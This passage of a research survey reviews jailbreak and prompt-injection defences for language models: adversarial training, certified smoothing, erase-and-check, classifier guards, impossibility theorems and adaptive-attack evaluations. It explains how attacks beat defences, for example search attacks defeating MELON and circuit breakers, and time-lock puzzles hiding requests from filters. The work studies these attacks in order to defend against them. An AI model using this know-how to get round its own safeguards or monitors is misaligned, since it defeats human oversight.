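Wei and colleagues argued that scale alone would not solve the problem, because it does not remove a conflict between training objectives and may widen the gap between what a model can do and what its safety training covers. They concluded that safety mechanisms need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect. The evidence since then is indirect. Stronger Claude models lose less accuracy when jailbroken, partly because they can decode requests that weaker ones can't, which fits the prediction about encodings. Angell, Brinkmann and He found the tighter relationship among larger models, but it concerns which attacks carry over between models, not how many succeed. A direct test would vary a model's size and keep its safety training the same.

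The Purple Problem is evidence that misspecified rewards are not the main cause of jailbreaks. If they were, clearer rules and better comparisons between replies should help most, but optimised suffixes still worked even though the rule was exact and the training examples were correctly labelled. Shida and colleagues attacked a model trained to reason explicitly about safety before answering, a method called deliberative alignment. Their small test suggests that this training did not protect the model from combined attack techniques, but they had no comparison model without it. Better specification can still settle how a model should respond to dual-use requests, where the right answer is in doubt.

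The adversarial-example account favours training against attacks, and so does the mismatched-generalisation account if the training covers enough kinds of attack. *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) describes jailbreaks as a failure of invariance, because rewording a request changes the reply even though the harmful intent stays the same. The method trains a model to respond to a disguised request as it already responds to the plain one. Its training data pairs 100 harmful requests with versions reworded by PAIR, and the test uses 100 different requests in the same format. Success on this test would show that the refusals carry over to new requests, but not that they carry over to attacks that use a suffix, a code or a new kind of story.

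## Defences and guarantees brought over from image models

Image researchers trained classifiers on attacks, proved that no attack within a given limit could succeed, and tried to detect altered pictures. Rando and colleagues argue that the training and the proofs were principled because researchers knew how far an attacker could change a picture. Most jailbreaks have no such limit, so anyone applying these defences to text needs a substitute for it.

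### Adversarial training over pixels and tokens

Adversarial training looks for parameters θ that keep the loss low even after an attacker has made the worst allowed change to each training picture. Mądry and colleagues write this as

min over θ of the average of [ max L(θ, x + δ, y) over all δ in S ],

where S is the set of allowed changes, such as an L∞ ball. At each training step, projected gradient descent looks for the worst δ, and the defender then adjusts θ to lower the loss on the altered picture. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no change in S can fool the classifier on it. In practice this falls short of a proof, because projected gradient descent may miss the true maximum. It also covers nothing outside S.

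In adversarial training for a language model, the inner maximization is over prompts. *HarmBench* (2024) presented R2D2, an early method of this kind that uses the GCG token search to generate suffixes during training. The objective makes a safe reply to the attacked prompt more likely and a harmful reply less likely. Another term preserves good answers to ordinary requests, since without it the model may learn to refuse everything.

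The inner search for attacks is the bottleneck in adversarial training. Xhonneux, Sordoni and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, count 2,565 forward passes and five backward passes for each R2D2 attack, which is about five steps of GCG. A full GCG run has 500 steps. Even with the shorter search, one weight update took 26 minutes on one processor, so the 2,000 updates in the original training would take about 36 days.

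In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) trained a model on harmful prompts written by people, because generating optimized attacks during training took too much computation. GCG suffixes still worked 95% to 96% of the time. When the researchers also trained the model away from harmful replies, it began repeating the same word in answer to almost everything.

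### Training against perturbed embeddings and hidden states

Xhonneux and colleagues avoid the token search by attacking the vectors that represent the tokens. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th token, the attacked prompt is

E(v₁) + δ₁, …, E(vₙ) + δₙ, with ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ ε for every i.

This again gives the attacker a continuous ball of perturbations, which ten steps of gradient descent are enough to search. Each update took 3.2 seconds and used a quarter as many examples as an R2D2 update. Training needed at least 299 times less computation than R2D2 overall.

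The resulting models also resisted attacks written in real text. PAIR's rewordings succeeded on 40% of requests against a model trained with R2D2 and on 10% against the same kind of model trained on perturbed embeddings. One small model withstood every attack in the main tests, but with only 40 test requests, its true failure rate could be around 7%. Fine-tuning without the perturbations brought no gain, so the improvement came from the perturbations.

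It is not obvious why they should help. The researchers set ε to between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding, and usually no other token is that close. The ball of radius ε around the original prompt therefore contains almost nothing else that a user could type.

*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers a partial explanation. It studies a simplified transformer that predicts a number from a series of examples while an attacker alters the last few. It proves an upper bound on the model's error under attack, and the bound falls as the perturbation radius used in training grows. But the proof assumes linear attention, randomly drawn regression problems and an attacker who makes bounded changes. The result may help explain suffix attacks, but it doesn't cover a request rewritten as a story.

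For suffix attacks, *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that training on suffixes of one length protects against quadratically longer ones, so doubling the suffix length used in training would quadruple the length covered.

Latent adversarial training applies bounded perturbations to a model's hidden states instead of its input. If f computes the hidden states at some layer from a prompt x, and g computes the reply from them, the attacker changes f(x) to f(x) + δ and the defender trains the model to reply safely anyway. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (2026) describes a version in which the perturbation has an L2 norm below 6 and is added at the embeddings and three later layers. This training could help because differently worded requests for the same thing may produce similar hidden states. *Latent Adversarial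 Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024) added such perturbations to existing kinds of safety training, and every training run took less than 12 hours.

Circuit breakers also work on hidden states, but without searching for attacks. The developer records the model's hidden states as it writes harmful text, then trains the model so that its states on the same text no longer point in the original direction. Another term in the training loss keeps the states for ordinary text close to where they were. The method relies on harmful replies passing through recognisable states whatever the prompt, so it is closer to a constraint on all outputs than to robustness around a single input.

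### From the ball to natural language

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) tested whether these defences also work against fluent prompts. They used a diffusion language model, which can fill in missing text anywhere in a document. Given a harmful reply, the model writes a prompt that might have led to it. These prompts are diverse and transfer between models much better than GCG suffixes do. The table shows success rates on 100 requests for versions of Llama 3 8B.

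| Training | GCG | PAIR | Best-of-N | Fluent prompts from the diffusion model | Any attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original safety training only | 39% | 30% | 99% | 98% | 100% |
| Perturbed embeddings | 4% | 13% | 0% | 88% | 88% |
| Perturbed hidden states | 9% | 15% | 0% | 94% | 94% |
| Circuit breakers | 3% | 9% | 56% | 92% | 94% |
| Embeddings and GCG suffixes (MixAT) | 4% | 3% | 2% | 77% | 77% |
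| Embeddings and fluent prompts (DAT) | 8% | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% |

Robustness to perturbations within the ball thus carries over to suffixes, random typos and PAIR's rewordings, but hardly at all to the diffusion model's prompts. *MixAT* (2025) reported that its robustness generalised to a wide range of attacks, and this held for the attacks it tested. GCG also succeeds much more often against circuit breakers when it uses the REINFORCE objective of Geisler and colleagues, a further weakness that the table doesn't show.

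Hu and colleagues explain the gap by separating two errors. The defender may fail to find the worst point near a training prompt, or may have too few training prompts to represent what people write. Embedding attacks reduce only the first error. The researchers' method, DAT, perturbs the embeddings of 1,600 prompts taken from the diffusion model. It needs both the prompts and the perturbations. Without the perturbations, fluent prompts succeeded 23% of the time, but Best-of-N succeeded 88%.

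The 32% figure probably makes DAT look better than it is, because the training and test prompts came from the same technique. DAT also reduced how often the model answered harmless requests that sound dangerous, from 66% to 46% on one set of them. The other models trained on perturbations answered about as many as the DAT model.

Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and the R2D2 model had partly learned to refuse requests phrased as commands. Nearly all the harmful requests in the training data were commands. The R2D2 model refused to tell a story when ordered to, but would explain how to make a bomb if the user asked politely.

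### Adversarial training against prompt injection

*SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, October 2026) made adversarial training on real text computationally practical for prompt injection. It uses PAIR to write the attacks, runs the searches for a whole batch of training examples at once, and keeps the best of 240 attempts for each example.

Their objective resembles the one for images more closely than any jailbreak defence can. An injected document has a clean version, and the right reply is whatever an undefended model would say about that clean version. If π₀ is the undefended model, the ideal model π* satisfies

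π*(y | injected input) = π₀(y | clean input).

Optimisers designed by AI agents had broken Meta-SecAlign, an earlier defence. It trained the model to stay close to a reference, the behaviour of π₀ on the injected input, but π₀ obeys the attacker on that input. Chen and colleagues changed only the reference. Across three adaptive attacks, adversarial training cut attack success rates by a factor of 1.5 to 14.5, and the new reference cut them by a further factor of 2.4 to 4.6.

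One of these attacks comes from an earlier study that broke 12 published defences. On a benchmark of agent tasks, with 800 attempts per task, the attack succeeded on 8.8% of tasks against the new model and 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The new model showed no noticeable loss on nine tests of ordinary ability. These attackers had no access to the weights, so the figures don't measure the model's resistance to attackers with that access.

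A jailbreak usually has no clean version with a known right answer. The nearest equivalent is the same request without the jailbreak, which helps only if the model already refuses it.

### Randomised smoothing

Adversarial training leaves open whether a stronger attack would succeed. Randomised smoothing can rule that out for images, within a limit. The defender adds Gaussian noise to a picture many times, classifies each noisy copy and returns the most common label. If σ is the standard deviation of the noise and p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, then no change with an L2 length below

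R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can alter the result. Here Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.9, Φ⁻¹(p) is 1.28 and the certified radius R is about 0.32.

An attack of length r shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies by r. For the worst possible classifier, all the copies with a different label lie on the side towards which the cloud moves. Even then, the probability of the top label falls only to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ), which is 68% for r = 0.2 and 50% for r = 0.32. Because the proof uses this worst case, the bound holds whatever the classifier's weights are and however the attacker searches.

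The radius of 0.32 is small. A perturbation of that length, spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values in a CIFAR-10 image, changes each value by about 1.5 steps out of 255, whereas the usual L∞ limit allows eight.

The defender also has to estimate p by sampling. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, the defender can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.38. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is 0.95. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) puts the usual number at tens to hundreds of thousands of copies per input, which is impractical for a large model that has to write a reply to each one.

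That paper adapts the method to models that accept images. A separate program labels every reply harmful or harmless, turning the model into a two-class classifier. The certificate then covers all pictures near a given one, as long as the program's labels are right. It doesn't protect against changes to the text. Schwinn and colleagues point out that even for image classifiers, a wide gap remained between what certificates could prove and what attacks could do, and they expect model size and the complexity of language to widen it.

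### Certificates for text

SmoothLLM replaces Gaussian noise with random changes to a prompt's characters. It makes N altered copies, gets a reply to each and goes with the majority. Its certificate concerns suffixes that are "k-unstable", meaning that the attack fails once k or more of the suffix's characters have changed. If α is the chance that the random changes disable the suffix in one copy, the defence succeeds with probability

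Σ C(N, t) · αᵗ · (1 − α)^(N−t), summed over t from N/2 to N,

where C(N, t) is the number of ways to choose t copies out of N. With N = 10 and α = 0.8, this is 99.4%. With α = 0.3 it is only 15%, so voting makes things worse when a single copy usually fails to disable the attack.

The value of α depends on k. For example, if the suffix is the second half of a 200-character prompt and 20 characters are changed at random, the chance that at least five of the changes fall in the suffix is over 99%, but the chance of at least 15 is under 2%. Nobody can know k for an attack that doesn't exist yet. SmoothLLM's certificate assumes that the attack is fragile, whereas Gaussian smoothing assumes only a limit on the attack's size.

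*Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) found that this assumption rarely holds exactly, because attack success rates fall gradually as more characters change instead of dropping to zero at some k. The paper allows an attack to survive k or more changes with probability ε. If ε is 0.4 and nearly every copy has enough changes, α is about 0.6 and the defence succeeds about 83% of the time. This is more realistic, but the defender now has to estimate ε from known attacks.

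Erase-and-check does not assume that adversarial suffixes are fragile. It runs a harmful-prompt filter on the submitted prompt, then on versions with the last token removed, the last two removed, and so on. To cover suffixes of up to 20 tokens, it makes 21 checks and rejects the prompt if the filter flags any version. If an attacker has added a suffix of at most 20 tokens to a harmful request, one of these versions is exactly the original request, so the method catches the attack whenever the filter would flag that request on its own. Certified detection rates for two filters were 92% and 99%.

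The certificate does not cover requests that the filter misses, or false alarms. If the filter wrongly flagged each version of a harmless prompt 1% of the time, independently, 21 checks would reject 19% of harmless prompts. In practice the mistakes would overlap, so the figure would be lower. The number of checks grows quickly as the certificate covers more kinds of attack. In a 100-token prompt, an inserted block of up to 20 tokens could be in about 1,800 places. If those tokens could be scattered anywhere, there would be about 7 × 10²⁰ combinations to check.

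Another approach, in *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (2026), classifies many random selections of a prompt's tokens and certifies how many token edits the majority verdict can withstand. Suppose the defender keeps 10 of 100 tokens each time and the attacker has edited five. Then 58% of the selections contain no edited token, so the edits can change at most 42% of the votes. If the classifier called over 92% of the original selections harmful, a majority will still be called harmful after the edits. Keeping 50 tokens would let the classifier see more of the request, but only 3% of the selections would then contain no edited token.

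None of the three certificates covers an attacker who paraphrases the request, though their theorems remain true for the attackers they assume. A paraphrase has no fragile suffix for random typos to break, and removing tokens from the end doesn't restore the original request. It may also change half of the tokens or more. With 50 of 100 tokens edited, fewer than one in a thousand selections of ten tokens would miss all the edits.

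Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026), in *Breaking the Assumptions*, tested SmoothLLM and erase-and-check against 100 fluent jailbreaks, mostly from public sources, on six open models. The average success rate was 13.3% without a defence, 15.2% with SmoothLLM and 13.2% with erase-and-check. The success rate with erase-and-check stayed the same however many tokens they erased.

The averages support the main conclusion, but the smaller differences are unreliable. Four of the six models refused every prompt without any defence, which left little to improve. The researchers emphasise that SmoothLLM raised the attack success rate on one model, Phi-4, from 24% to 38%. But the rate on Phi-4 also fell from 24% to 11% with a perplexity filter that never flagged a prompt. The filter can't have caused that drop, so changes of this size may be noise.

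### Why detectors failed for images

Attackers broke the detectors that researchers had built for altered images, including some whose weights were secret, as Jain and colleagues recount. Florian Tramèr later showed that this was no accident, because a good detector would solve the original problem. Suppose a detector accepts all clean pictures, and a classifier labels correctly every picture within distance ε of a clean one that the detector accepts. The defender can then build a robust classifier as follows:

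1. Take a possibly altered picture x′ that is within ε/2 of some clean picture x.
2. Search all pictures within ε/2 of x′ for one that the detector accepts. There is at least one, namely x.
3. Output the classifier's label for the picture found. It is within ε of x, so its label is correct.

"Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them" shows that a detector robust to changes of a given size can be turned into a classifier robust to changes half that size. The classifier searches near the input for a point the detector accepts, then returns that point's label. The search would take far too long to run, but it shows that the robust detector is about as hard to obtain as the robust classifier. The argument assumes that every altered input lies within a fixed distance of a clean original. A jailbreak detector has no clean original to recover, and its job is to recognise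 harmful content in a prompt or reply.

Defences that detect signs of an attack, rather than harmful content, have worked poorly for text too. Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter caught every GCG suffix they tried but also flagged about one in ten harmless prompts.

### Classifiers around deployed models

Developers of deployed models now rely heavily on classifiers that look for the content itself. One classifier reads the prompt and another reads the reply as the model writes it, and either can stop the exchange. The reply classifier checks the rule about outputs directly, whatever the prompt looked like. An attacker needs a single prompt that gets past both classifiers and the model's own refusals and still produces a useful answer. Developers can keep the classifiers' weights secret and retrain them without changing the model. Jain and colleagues consider this kind of secrecy realistic,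 and note that Apple's Face ID and YouTube's copyright detector depend on it.

Anthropic published the best-known figures in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). It trained the classifiers on data generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content, mainly about chemical and biological weapons. Red-teamers were offered a reward for breaking the system, but in an estimated 3,000-plus hours, none found a universal jailbreak, which is a single method that gets detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions.

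The version that red-teamers attacked was an early prototype that refused too many harmless requests to be practical. Anthropic then built a less strict version, which raised refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. The red-teaming result and these figures therefore come from different systems.

In a public challenge in February 2025, 339 participants spent an estimated 3,700 hours trying to break an improved version. Four of them got through all eight levels, one with a universal jailbreak, and Anthropic paid out $55,000. The result shows roughly how much effort an attack takes.

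In January 2026, Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* described a design in which a light classifier, which relies partly on the model's own activations, screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger one. This used a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier that reads every exchange in full. The refusal rate on ordinary traffic was 0.05%, and the red-teaming lasted over 1,700 hours. The low refusal rates make classifiers practical to deploy, but they provide no guarantee comparable to a certified radius, and the strongest attack in Anthropic's later study of jailbroken models usually got past the company's filters.

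### Theoretical limits

Some researchers have tried to prove that no defence can work. Su, Kempe and Ullrich (2024), in *Mission Impossible*, split a prompt into a concept, such as a particular weapon, and a query, which is the wording around it. For each concept there are n possible replies, and a model assigns a probability to each. The model counts as jailbroken if the harmful replies have a total probability of at least p. The attacker may change only the query, and can thereby move the model's probabilities towards harm by up to a distance ε. The theorem states that a jailbreak exists with probability at least

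1 − γ · (1 − Φ(a + ε√(n − 1))).

The number a grows with the share of replies that are harmful. γ measures how strongly training has concentrated models in the region where the attacker can't push them into harmful replies, compared with an even spread over all possible probabilities. The theorem's probability is over the models that training might have produced, not over prompts.

Suppose there are 1,001 replies, 20 of them harmful, with p = 0.05 and ε = 0.2. If we treat the paper's approximate formula for a as exact, the bound is 1 − 0.034γ. If γ is 1, at least 97% of models have a jailbreak. Once γ exceeds about 30, the bound is below zero and therefore uninformative. Safety training is meant to make γ large, and with a thousand possible replies it could be enormous, but nobody has measured it for a real model.

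The theorem's other assumptions vary in plausibility. Su and colleagues assume that safety training leaves harmful replies possible, which is true of current models. They also assume that an attacker can shift the probabilities by ε. This presupposes much of what a defender would dispute, though successful attacks show that it often holds. The theorem also requires the model to answer without a filter. A program that blocks harmful replies removes them from the possible outputs, so the theorem doesn't apply to the whole system.

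Su and colleagues used the argument to change safety training. The usual method keeps a model's behaviour on harmful prompts close to that of its earlier version. Their method instead keeps it close to the earlier version's behaviour on a safer prompt, much as SecPO does with clean inputs. The average success rate of 11 attacks fell from 42% to 37%.

In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025), Ball, Gluch and colleagues prove that for some language models, no efficient filter can distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, which are encrypted messages that take a known amount of computation to open. If the model has enough computing power to open a puzzle but the filter doesn't, the filter can't detect whether the request inside is harmful.

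This result assumes that such puzzles are secure, that the filter has much less computing power than the model, and that the model will open a puzzle and follow the instructions inside. Cryptographers widely accept the first assumption. The second describes many deployed systems, because a filter that used as much computing power as the model would double the computation for every reply. The third is the weakest for current chatbots, but it is more plausible for agents that can run code. The result covers filters that read prompts, and extending it to classifiers that read the finished answer requires a separate proof and further assumptions. An operator could also block every message the filter can't read, but would then refuse some honest users who send encrypted or compressed files.

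## How robustness is tested

Most defences for language models have no certificate of robustness. The evidence for them is that attempts to break them have failed, and this evidence is only as good as the attempts. Image researchers learned how misleading a failed attack can be after many defences looked strong when they appeared but were broken soon afterwards.

### Lessons from broken image defences

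In 2017, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed all ten detectors of altered images they tested (*Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, 2026). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had just accepted. Seven of them seemed robust mainly because they gave the attacker no useful gradient.

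Suppose a defence rounds every colour value to the nearest multiple of 16 before the classifier sees the picture. A tiny change to a pixel usually disappears in the rounding, so the gradient is zero and projected gradient descent has no direction to follow. The pictures that fool the classifier still exist. To find them, the attacker runs each picture through the rounding step as usual, but computes the gradient as if that step left its input unchanged. If g is the added step and f the classifier, and g(x) ≈ x, the approximation is

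∇ₓ f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f(z), evaluated at z = g(x).

If a defence randomly alters pictures, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws. With methods like these, Athalye and colleagues broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training did not depend on hiding the gradient, and its accuracy under attack stayed at 47%.

Designers of later defences tried to attack their own work, but Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) still broke 13 of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*. No single strategy would have worked against all 13, and the researchers concluded that adaptive attacks, which are designed against the particular defence under test, cannot be automated.

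In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues advise testers to assume that the attacker knows how the defence works, and to look for attacks that could defeat it. Running published attacks with their default settings is not enough, because the attacks' designers tuned those settings on older defences. Testers should also count a classifier as failing on a picture if any attack on that picture succeeds. If two attacks each fool the classifier on a different half of the pictures, its robust accuracy is zero, not 50%.

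An attack can also fail because of a mistake in the attack, so the guide includes sanity checks:

- An attacker with no limit on the size of the change should always succeed.
- A larger limit or more computation should never make an attack less successful.
- An attacker who uses gradients should do at least as well as one who doesn't.
- Random sampling inside the ball should not find errors that a gradient attack missed.

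With an L∞ limit of 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, an attacker can turn every picture into the same uniform grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If a test on CIFAR-10 reports 40% accuracy at that limit, the attack is faulty.

### Why the checks are weaker for text

An image attacker with no limit on the perturbation can replace the whole picture, so the attack should always succeed. If it succeeds only 60% of the time, the tester knows that something is wrong with the attack. Jailbreak testing lacks this check because no prompt is guaranteed to work, so a 60% success rate may mean that the attack is weak or that the model is hard to break. Schwinn and colleagues pointed out in early 2025 that automated attacks typically fell well short of 100% even against undefended models, and that breaking models reliably took considerable manual effort. They suggested planting a hidden input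 that unlocks a key, which would restore the check.

The check on computation has a different problem, because a longer jailbreak search may make a target phrase more likely without making a harmful answer more likely. An attacker guided by a score can also find ways to raise the score without getting closer to a jailbreak. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes one that did this by repeating a string many times. The higher score revealed nothing about the defence, since it came from language models' tendency to echo repeated text.

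Image researchers also took it as a good sign when doubling an attack's number of steps changed nothing, since this suggested that there was no stronger attack left to find. That inference is unsafe for text. One automated search by Nasr and colleagues usually stopped improving after 100 to 200 of its 800 permitted queries. It failed in about nine of 29 test scenarios, and people found working attacks in all of them.

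For images, it is a warning sign if an attack without gradients does better than one with gradients. For text this is common, so the comparison is not meaningful, and Nasr and colleagues generally recommend attacks that work directly on the wording.

### Twelve defences under adaptive attack

*The Attacker Moves Second*, an October 2025 paper with many authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences' designers had mostly tested them with fixed lists of old attack prompts or general-purpose optimisers not tailored to the defence, and most had reported attack success rates near zero.

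Nasr and colleagues used four kinds of attacker. All of them repeatedly propose an input, score the result, keep the most promising attempts and adjust.

| Attacker | Method |
|---|---|
| Gradient | The GCG token search |
| Reinforcement learning | A language model proposes a text, sees the reply and a score, and tries again for five rounds. Training on 32 such sessions per example makes high-scoring proposals more likely. |
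| Evolutionary search | A language model rewrites earlier attempts, and another model rates the results from 1 to 10. The search keeps a varied collection of the best. |
| People | More than 500 participants compete for $20,000 in prizes |

The researchers chose the attacks they thought most likely to work against each defence, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most defences. For example, the reinforcement learning attack reached 100% against circuit breakers. They also checked by hand that the successes were not scoring errors.

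Meta-SecAlign is one of the 12 defences. Its paper had reported a 2% attack success rate on the fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email and booking travel. The evolutionary search succeeded against it 96% of the time.

Another defence, MELON, runs the model twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material the model has read. If the model attempts the same action in both runs, the material probably contains instructions. On Llama 3.3 70B, AgentDojo's standard attack succeeded 23% of the time against MELON. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence. When the researchers gave it a description of how MELON works, it soon found instructions that took effect in only one of the two runs, and succeeded 95% of the time.

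The study also shows that testing with a fixed attack can reveal little about robustness. Against GPT-5 Mini with no added defence, the standard attack succeeded 0% of the time and the search succeeded 75% of the time. A defence that did nothing would therefore have received a perfect score if it had been tested on that model with the standard attack.

The PIGuard filter resisted the search best, but the search still succeeded 71% of the time with Gemini 2.5 Pro as the underlying model. The filter also reduced the share of ordinary tasks that Gemini completed from 74% to 39%.

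These tests used prompt injections against ten of the 12 defences and jailbreaks against only two, so they provide less evidence about jailbreak defences than the total suggests. Nasr and colleagues also left out defences in which the model plans all its actions before it reads any untrusted text. Injections cannot succeed against such defences in most of the chosen scenarios, but the defences work only for a limited set of tasks. SecPO later held up much better against the same kind of search, so it is difficult but possible for a defence to withstand a strong adaptive attack.

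### People against algorithms

At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both people and the evolutionary search attempted, while the search succeeded in 69% of them. This comparison favours the people, because many of them could try each scenario and the search had a single run. Of the three participants who attempted all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75%, and the search did better than the other two.

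Simple algorithms are much better than people at constructing image attacks. A person can't tell by looking at a picture of a cat which of its 3,072 pixel values to raise by three steps, but an algorithm can use the gradient to find out at once. People still had to work out how to get a useful gradient from each new defence. With text, people can also write the attack itself. They can read a refusal, guess what caused it and think of a more convincing pretext.

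A search algorithm needs a score that shows which failed attempt came closest. A yes-or-no result can't show this because every failure gets the same result. Nasr and colleagues did not find token probabilities useful either, so they gave their search the model's replies, which made it work more as a person would. They regard image attacks as the exception in computer security, where people usually find new attacks with the help of tools and automatic search alone is enough only for simple problems such as guessing passwords.

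Newer methods automate more of the adaptation. In the pop-up tests by Zhang and colleagues, a language model rewrote each pop-up for up to 10 rounds, using the defence's own explanations or the agent's responses. The average success rate was about 92% across 10 defence set-ups for agents that see only screenshots, and about the same across 11 set-ups for agents that also read the page's code.

*Red-TTT* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) updates the attacking model's weights during the attack on each request and trains it to maximize its best score across attempts instead of its average. An attacker that scores 0 on 119 attempts and 1 on the last has broken the model, while one that scores 0.5 every time has not, despite its higher average. With 120 attempts per request, the method succeeded 72.4% of the time on average, compared with 55.9% for a Best-of-N baseline.

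In *AutoRISE* (2026), a coding agent rewrites the attack program, for example by adding stages or treating targets differently. The agents in *Claudini* similarly rewrote token optimisers. These results weaken the 2020 conclusion that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Human attackers outperformed automated ones in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), but the best automated attackers may have closed the gap since then.

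### Repeating a test

Researchers can rerun an old image classifier years later and get the same labels, but companies often patch their language models without notice. Some commercial models soon became resistant to the suffixes that had worked on them in 2023, and Schwinn and colleagues point out that outsiders cannot tell whether the developers improved the model or added a filter.

They suggested that companies give researchers access to fixed versions for a guaranteed period. They also expected few outsiders to re-test published defences, because attacks on language models take so much computation and effort. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which appeared eight months later, was such a re-test, but many of its authors worked at large AI companies, which fits the concern about resources.

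MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, tried to make jailbreak results more comparable. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, sent 264 harmful requests to eight open-weight models, first in plain form and then reworked with known jailbreak techniques. They judged both sets of replies by the same published safety standard and computed

resilience gap = share of safe replies to plain requests − share of safe replies under attack.

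The table shows the share of unsafe replies for three of the 11 kinds of harm, and the gap in percentage points.

| Kind of harm | Plain requests | Under attack | Resilience gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violent crimes | 1.56% | 16.67% | 15.11 |
| Indiscriminate weapons | 3.65% | 17.85% | 14.20 |
| Sexual content | 20.31% | 17.67% | −2.64 |
| All 11 kinds | 11.08% | 18.65% | 7.57 |

Comparing the models' replies with and without the attacks isolates the attacks' effect, but it does not measure how safe a model is. Under attack, the models gave unsafe replies slightly less often about violent crimes than about sexual content, even though the attacks raised the rate of unsafe replies far more for violent crimes.

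Three large models, Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6, had negative gaps, meaning that they gave fewer unsafe replies under attack than without it. They may have recognised the jailbreaks and refused, or failed to understand the reworked requests. The judge may also have misclassified their replies. On replies that people had labelled, it missed 16.4% of the unsafe ones and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. At those error rates, it would flag at least 37.9% of any large set of replies, but it flagged only 18.65% of those under attack. The labelled replies must therefore have been unusually hard to judge, and the judge's error rate on the whole benchmark is unknown.

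Even this careful design had problems with repeatability. Maple and colleagues left out closed models, partly because the companies' terms may forbid such tests. They lost two of their ten chosen models when the hosting company changed what it offered. They could not always reproduce the success rates published by an attack's inventors, in part because studies define success differently. They also keep the attack prompts secret so that developers cannot train on them, so outsiders need permission to repeat the test.

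The benchmark uses known jailbreak techniques in single messages and does not adapt them to each model. A small gap therefore shows resistance to familiar jailbreaks, but by the standard of *The Attacker Moves Second*, it is weak evidence of resistance to an attacker who studies the model.

### Narrow problems or real attackers

Rando and colleagues and Schwinn and colleagues both think researchers should work more on narrow, precisely defined problems. Rando and colleagues argue that if the field cannot make progress on those, it has little hope of solving vaguer ones. The N-gram limit of Boreiko and colleagues is one attempt to define such a problem for text.

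Image research gives this view some support. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen slowly, but researchers can measure the rise because they kept the same dataset and perturbation limit. No jailbreak measure has stayed fixed for nearly as long.

Rando and colleagues also present the opposing view, that the Lp ball was always a simplified stand-in and the field has now chosen to study real attackers, who are not limited to it. On this view, the work looks less orderly because the problem is harder. Schwinn and colleagues raise two objections to their own proposal. Real attackers have to get past filters and account monitoring as well as the model, and models change so quickly that the solution to a small problem may be obsolete before anyone can use it.

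These objections are strong when a narrow test is used to decide whether a product is safe, but much weaker when it is used to find out whether an optimiser or a defence works at all. The 12 defences in *The Attacker Moves Second* failed under realistic, open-ended attack, but their designers could have found most of the weaknesses earlier by running a stronger attack on the same benchmarks.

Another reply is that newer models are harder to break in practice, so the field must be making progress. There is evidence for this. In the tests by Nasr and colleagues, the search needed a median of 58 queries for its first success against GPT-5 Mini without added defences, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 14 for the older Llama 3.3. Rando and colleagues accept that the claim may be generally true, but think it mostly describes the average case. If s(a) is the success rate of attack a, and w(a)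 is the share of attempts that use it, then

average-case rate = Σ w(a) · s(a), and worst-case rate = the largest s(a).

A developer can greatly lower the average attack success rate by blocking common attacks, without changing the worst case. In one task from the human competition, 11.1% of submissions succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Pro with reasoning turned on, and 0.4% succeeded when MELON was added. These rates depend on who takes part, and they rose with some other defences. But even if MELON made the typical attempt 28 times less likely to succeed, at least one attack still worked, and others could copy it.

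Ordinary testing is poor at finding the worst case. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random inputs. A million random tests have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure, while an attacker may be able to search for it directly. As models become more capable, a single successful attack can do more damage, so a lower average attack success rate does not necessarily mean less risk.

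A falling success rate could also mean that attacks have not kept up with the models. Researchers could check this by running old and new attacks on both old and new models. If a new attack breaks the old model easily but fails on the new one, the new model is probably more robust. If only the old attacks fail on the new model, its developers may have just trained it against those attacks. For closed models, this comparison is possible only if companies keep the old versions available.
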